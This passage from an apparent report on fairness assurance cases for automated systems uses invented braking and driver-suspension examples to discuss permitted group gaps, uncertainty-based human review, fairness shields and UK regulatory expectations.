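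The organisation lists every affected group and records what the group gains, what risk it still faces and how the system limits the group's choices. It then compares the groups. No group may face risk without any benefit, and a group that gains very little should get a larger benefit or compensation. The organisation also checks that the system will not entrench existing inequalities. A mixed team and the affected people, or their representatives, then adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the richest party does not dominate.

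The rule about groups that carry only risk raises a difficult question when applied to emergency braking, because a needless stop endangers the driver behind while the brake mainly protects other people. A carmaker could reply that drivers are pedestrians at other times. That is true of most drivers, but it would not satisfy a motorcyclist injured by a needless stop.

The template does not specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Porter and colleagues say that how to measure discriminatory bias, and how much of it to accept, are open research questions. Their only example is an imaginary robotaxi service. Habli and colleagues build the template into a larger structure, the BIG argument, which links the ethical case to safety cases for the whole system and for the AI model inside it. This makes it harder for an organisation to improve safety at the expense of fairness without saying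 so, but the organisation still has to choose its own limits.

### Two short cases

The table sketches a case for an emergency brake and one for a ride-hailing platform that suspends drivers for suspected fraud. All the figures are invented.

| | Pedestrian braking | Account suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The brake protects every tested group of pedestrians about as well as an adult in ordinary clothes | Honest drivers in every group run about the same risk of suspension |
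| Conditions | 20 to 50 km/h, dry roads, day and night, one software version | Suspected fraud only, one country, one software version and threshold |
| Permitted gap | Miss rate at most 5 percentage points above the adult's, and no group worse off than with the previous version | False alarm rate at most twice that of the group with the lowest rate |
| Evidence before release | 1,000 simulated runs per group, with a sample repeated on a track | Three months in which the software only flags accounts, while staff investigate every flag and a random sample of the rest |
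| Monitoring | Group tests before every update; quarterly review of collisions and hard braking | Monthly count of wrongful suspensions in each group |
| Complaints | Anyone can report a failure by number plate, and organisations can report patterns | Appeal to a person who can restore the account, with an answer in 24 hours |
| Withdrawal | Return to the previous version and stop selling cars with the faulty one | The software stops suspending people and only flags accounts for staff |

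The brake has two limits because a better average can hide a loss for one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They argue that reducing total harm is necessary but not sufficient, especially if risk shifts onto a vulnerable group. The second limit would stop a carmaker from improving detection of adults by making detection of children worse, even if the gap stayed below 5 points.

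The comparison has to be between the new software and the previous software in the same car. Koopman and Widen warn that a new car can look safer than the average car on the road just because it has better equipment.

The carmaker should have to show that the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is below the 5-point limit, because the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Suppose the car misses the adult dummy in 5 runs out of 100 and the child dummy in 9. The measured gap is 4 points, but with so few runs the true gap could plausibly be as large as 11, so the car would fail. If 1,000 runs with each dummy produced 50 misses for the adult and 60 for the child, the top of the interval would be about 3 points and the car would pass. A carmaker that tests too little therefore fails under this rule. If cars failed only when a gap was proven, testing less would make it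 easier to pass.

The amount of evidence available restricts how strict the limit for suspensions can be. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent takes about 4,700 honest drivers per group. Distinguishing 0.5 percent from 0.6 percent takes about 86,000, which only a very large platform could manage. A twofold gap is a lot to allow, so the platform should commit to tightening the limit as its monthly counts accumulate.

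Test results are only part of the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, with testing as one step among many. It criticises recent safety cases for advanced AI that rely on finding no problem just before release. The brake's safety case should therefore record how many children the training images contained and why the engineers chose the camera's resolution.

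The withdrawal rules differ because switching off an unfair brake would make things worse. A brake that saves 80 percent of adults and 60 percent of children is unfair, but switching it off would save no one. The remedy is to restore an earlier version if that was better for children, and otherwise to leave the brake on while engineers correct it by a fixed date. Drivers would lose nothing if the software stopped suspending them, and the platform could go back to human investigators the same day, as long as it still employed some.

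### Where people come back in

Nobody approves an individual braking or suspension in these two cases, but people still make decisions before and after. Engineers and managers set the thresholds and the permitted gap. If they put these in writing before they see any results, they cannot quietly change the limit to fit the results.

After release, somebody has to review the system's overall results. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard study suggested that people may be better at this than at checking single cases. Reviewers can also see patterns that no driver or pedestrian can, such as a rise in wrongful suspensions among older drivers after an update.

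Appeals bring in facts that the software never had. A platform's reviewer can learn, for example, that a suspicious detour went round a burst water main. Upheld appeals also add to the monthly count of wrongful suspensions.

A named person needs the power to stop the system, which the lawyers who knew about Robodebt's flaw lacked. An assurance case should therefore name the manager who must act when the system crosses a limit, and a regulator or board member who can act if the manager does not.

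### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Software can also bring a person in before the decision, but only when its prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this where a person makes the final decision with a model's help. In selective abstention, the software hides predictions that are too uncertain, and the person decides unaided. In selective friction, the person sees every prediction, but uncertain ones carry a yellow flag meant to make the person slow down and think.

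Both need a measure of uncertainty. The paper uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's estimated probability of a yes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50 percent. If a lender sets the threshold at 0.72, the software treats every applicant with an estimated chance of repaying between about 20 and 80 percent as uncertain.

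This threshold does not depend on group membership, but it can still affect groups differently. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay. One has ten years of credit records and gets an estimate of 95 percent. The other arrived in the country last year, so the model has little data and estimates 70 percent. Under abstention, only the newcomer's application goes to a loan officer, who decides without the model's help. The newcomer waits longer, and the decision depends on which officer picks up the file.

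Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to avoid mistakes. But it would have to explain why it had not used a less harmful alternative, such as correcting the model's probabilities for the affected group, setting a different threshold for that group or using flags.

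They consider flags legally safer because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the information in the prediction. But flags can also do harm, and they worry most about the model tentatively recommending a loan and the officer refusing it after seeing the flag. Research they cite found that most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Some people override well, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them beforehand. The paper analyses hypothetical cases in lending and criminal justice and has no experiment of its own, so it shows how discrimination could arise but not how often it does.

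In recruitment, the regulator may object if only some candidates are sent to a human reviewer. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers, tells employers that use meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. An employer would find that hard to do if its recruiters looked only at candidates for whom the system's result is uncertain. It could instead treat the whole stage as automated and give every candidate the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

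For account suspensions, much of the unfairness depends on what happens while a case awaits review. If the platform blocks uncertain accounts until somebody reviews them, the groups with more uncertain cases lose more income. Keeping those accounts open is usually fairer, because honest drivers lose nothing and the platform can spread the loss from any extra fraud over all its business.

An emergency brake cannot wait for a person to decide, and even the one-second pause in Uber's test car used up time it needed for braking. When a detection is uncertain, the system can give a warning and brake partially. But if its detections are less certain for children than for adults, it will brake more gently for children, so tests that compare groups have to measure impact speeds.

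### Correcting decisions as they accumulate

Another technical aid, the fairness shield, changes the decisions themselves. It is a small program that sits between a decision system and the people it makes decisions about, and overturns some decisions to keep the difference between groups within a set limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents one that can be used without knowing how the original system works. For each person, the shield receives their group, the system's recommendation and a penalty score for changing it.

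Suppose a lender wants the approval rates of two groups to differ by no more than 10 percentage points over every 100 applicants. After 99 decisions it has approved 30 of 50 people in group A (60 percent) and 24 of 49 in group B (49 percent). If the last applicant is from group B and the model recommends refusal, refusing would make the gap 12 points, so the shield approves the loan and the gap becomes 10. If the last applicant is from group A and the model recommends approval, the shield refuses, which brings the gap just below 10.

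The shield also plans ahead, because leaving every correction to the end could have a high cost or be impossible. It works backwards from the final applicant, giving a final result within the limit a cost of zero and one outside it an infinite cost. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of changing the current decision with the average cost of the corrections it would otherwise expect to make later, and chooses the option with the lower cost. It only has to track the number of applicants and approvals in each group, so preparing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

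Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public datasets, including the Florida reoffending records and German credit records. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit in 44 percent of cases when it applied to approval rates, and in 65 percent when it applied to approval rates among people who deserved approval. With a shield, they were always within the limit at the end of the period. Over repeated periods, the best shield recalculated its plan at the start of each period and stayed within the limit in every run. A simpler shield did so in only 56 percent of runs when the limit applied to approval rates among people who deserved approval.

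Some of those breaches were probably due to chance. If a perfectly even-handed lender approves half of all applicants and sees 50 from each group per period, the gap between the groups' approval rates will exceed 10 percentage points in about one period in four. In those periods, a shield would overturn sound decisions.

The loss in accuracy depends on how fairness is measured. With a 10-point limit on the gap in approval rates, shields that covered a single period lost mostly less than 4 percent on average and never more than 9. Over repeated periods, the version that recalculated its plan lost about 2 percent at most, while the simpler version lost up to 12. When a single-period shield applied the limit only to people who deserved approval, the loss was about 18 to 20 percent on the Florida records by race and more than 50 percent on the German records by gender. This second measure is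 the relevant one for account suspensions because it compares how often honest users keep their accounts, but it requires the platform to learn the truth about each case soon after deciding it.

The people affected by the decisions a shield changes have a stronger objection. In the lending example, the last applicant from group A loses a loan because of their group and their place in the queue. Sargeant and colleagues explain that British law allows almost no justification for treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. They do not discuss shields, but a shield that refuses people by sex or race would probably break that rule. A British organisation whose shield used ethnicity would also be processing sensitive data, so most of the old restrictions on solely automated decisions would apply.

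A newer design, the energy shield, makes the correction gradual. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a website that should give two advertisers about half its space each, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. An ordinary shield does nothing until one advertiser's share is about to fall below 40 percent, and then overrides every decision that would push it lower. An energy shield overrides such decisions with a probability that rises with the distance from the target. If that probability is four times the square of the distance, it is 1 percent when the share is 45 percent, 4 percent at 40 percent and 16 percent at 30 percent.

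The paper proves that a suitable energy shield keeps the share within the tolerated range with high probability and brings it to the target in the long run. Advertisers who buy thousands of slots have little reason to mind a random correction, but a loan applicant has good reason to object if a random draw reverses their approval. The gradual shield also still has to know everyone's group.

For decisions about people's livelihoods, the counting part of a shield is more useful than the part that overturns decisions. It can alert the manager when the gap approaches the limit, so that the manager can look for the cause. An emergency brake should not have a shield at all, because the shield could equalise miss rates by making it brake less often for adults.

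### What authorities ask for

The draft safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act set no figure for how much extra risk to one group counts as disproportionate. A company applying for authorisation may therefore have to propose a permitted gap between groups and defend it, much as in the braking case above.

The UK Government published advice in 2022 that calls for reports on training data and for independent scrutiny, and these details belong in a safety case. If a vehicle's driving conditions change substantially, the company should compare its training data with them again. If the training data separate children from adults, the safety case should say so and explain how the company will prevent unfair results. After authorisation, companies would send the regulator regular reports on safety, fairness and privacy. The strongest sanctions would include a recall and the loss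 of authorisation.

In recruitment, the ICO expects employers to test regularly for bias and act on what they find. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) presents monthly reviews only as good practice to consider, a weaker position than Dechert's summary suggested. Asking suppliers about their own bias tests is also good practice.

British public bodies have a firmer duty to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that it was biased, because the failure to investigate was itself the breach. Sargeant and colleagues note that the duty begins when a public body buys the software and continues while it uses it. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

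Organisations can follow IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE. Under the standard, they should keep a "bias profile", a record of how they have considered bias throughout a system's life. They should also identify the people the system affects, check whether the data represent them and watch for changes after release. The standard describes a process but sets no limit on differences between groups, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a system that treats one group much worse.

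### Who checks the case?

Critics of assurance cases usually object that developers write their own and look only for supporting evidence. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what the organisation already believed. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to the same danger. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible.

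Defenders reply that a written case gives outsiders something to contest. This is convincing when the case is specific, but not when it says only that the company "takes fairness seriously". If a carmaker lists the groups it tested, an organisation of wheelchair users can see that wheelchair users are missing and demand a test that includes them, without needing the code or a statistician.

The reply fails if outsiders cannot see the safety case. The 2022 British advice recommends that companies publish a summary of the authorised safety case, but a summary could say that the company had tested the car with child dummies and omit that it did so only in daylight. Companies have a fair claim to keep some details secret, such as the design of the detector, but a much weaker claim to hide which groups they tested, in what conditions, how many times and with what results.

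Some critics have proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case", which sets out the dangers instead of the reasons for confidence. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed the idea and rejected it. A more modest change is to have someone outside the development team write the strongest argument against each claim, and to publish it with the developer's answer. A developer who pays for that criticism can choose a gentle critic, so the regulator should choose the critic when the stakes are high.

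Outsiders also need someone who has to answer them. New York's employers publish bias ratios, but the city's law does not require them to state an acceptable ratio or act on a bad one. If an employer published an assurance case that set the largest permitted gap between groups and a rule for withdrawing the software, a rejected candidate could ask why software that exceeded the limit was still in use. The employer could set a generous limit, but it would have to defend that limit in public.
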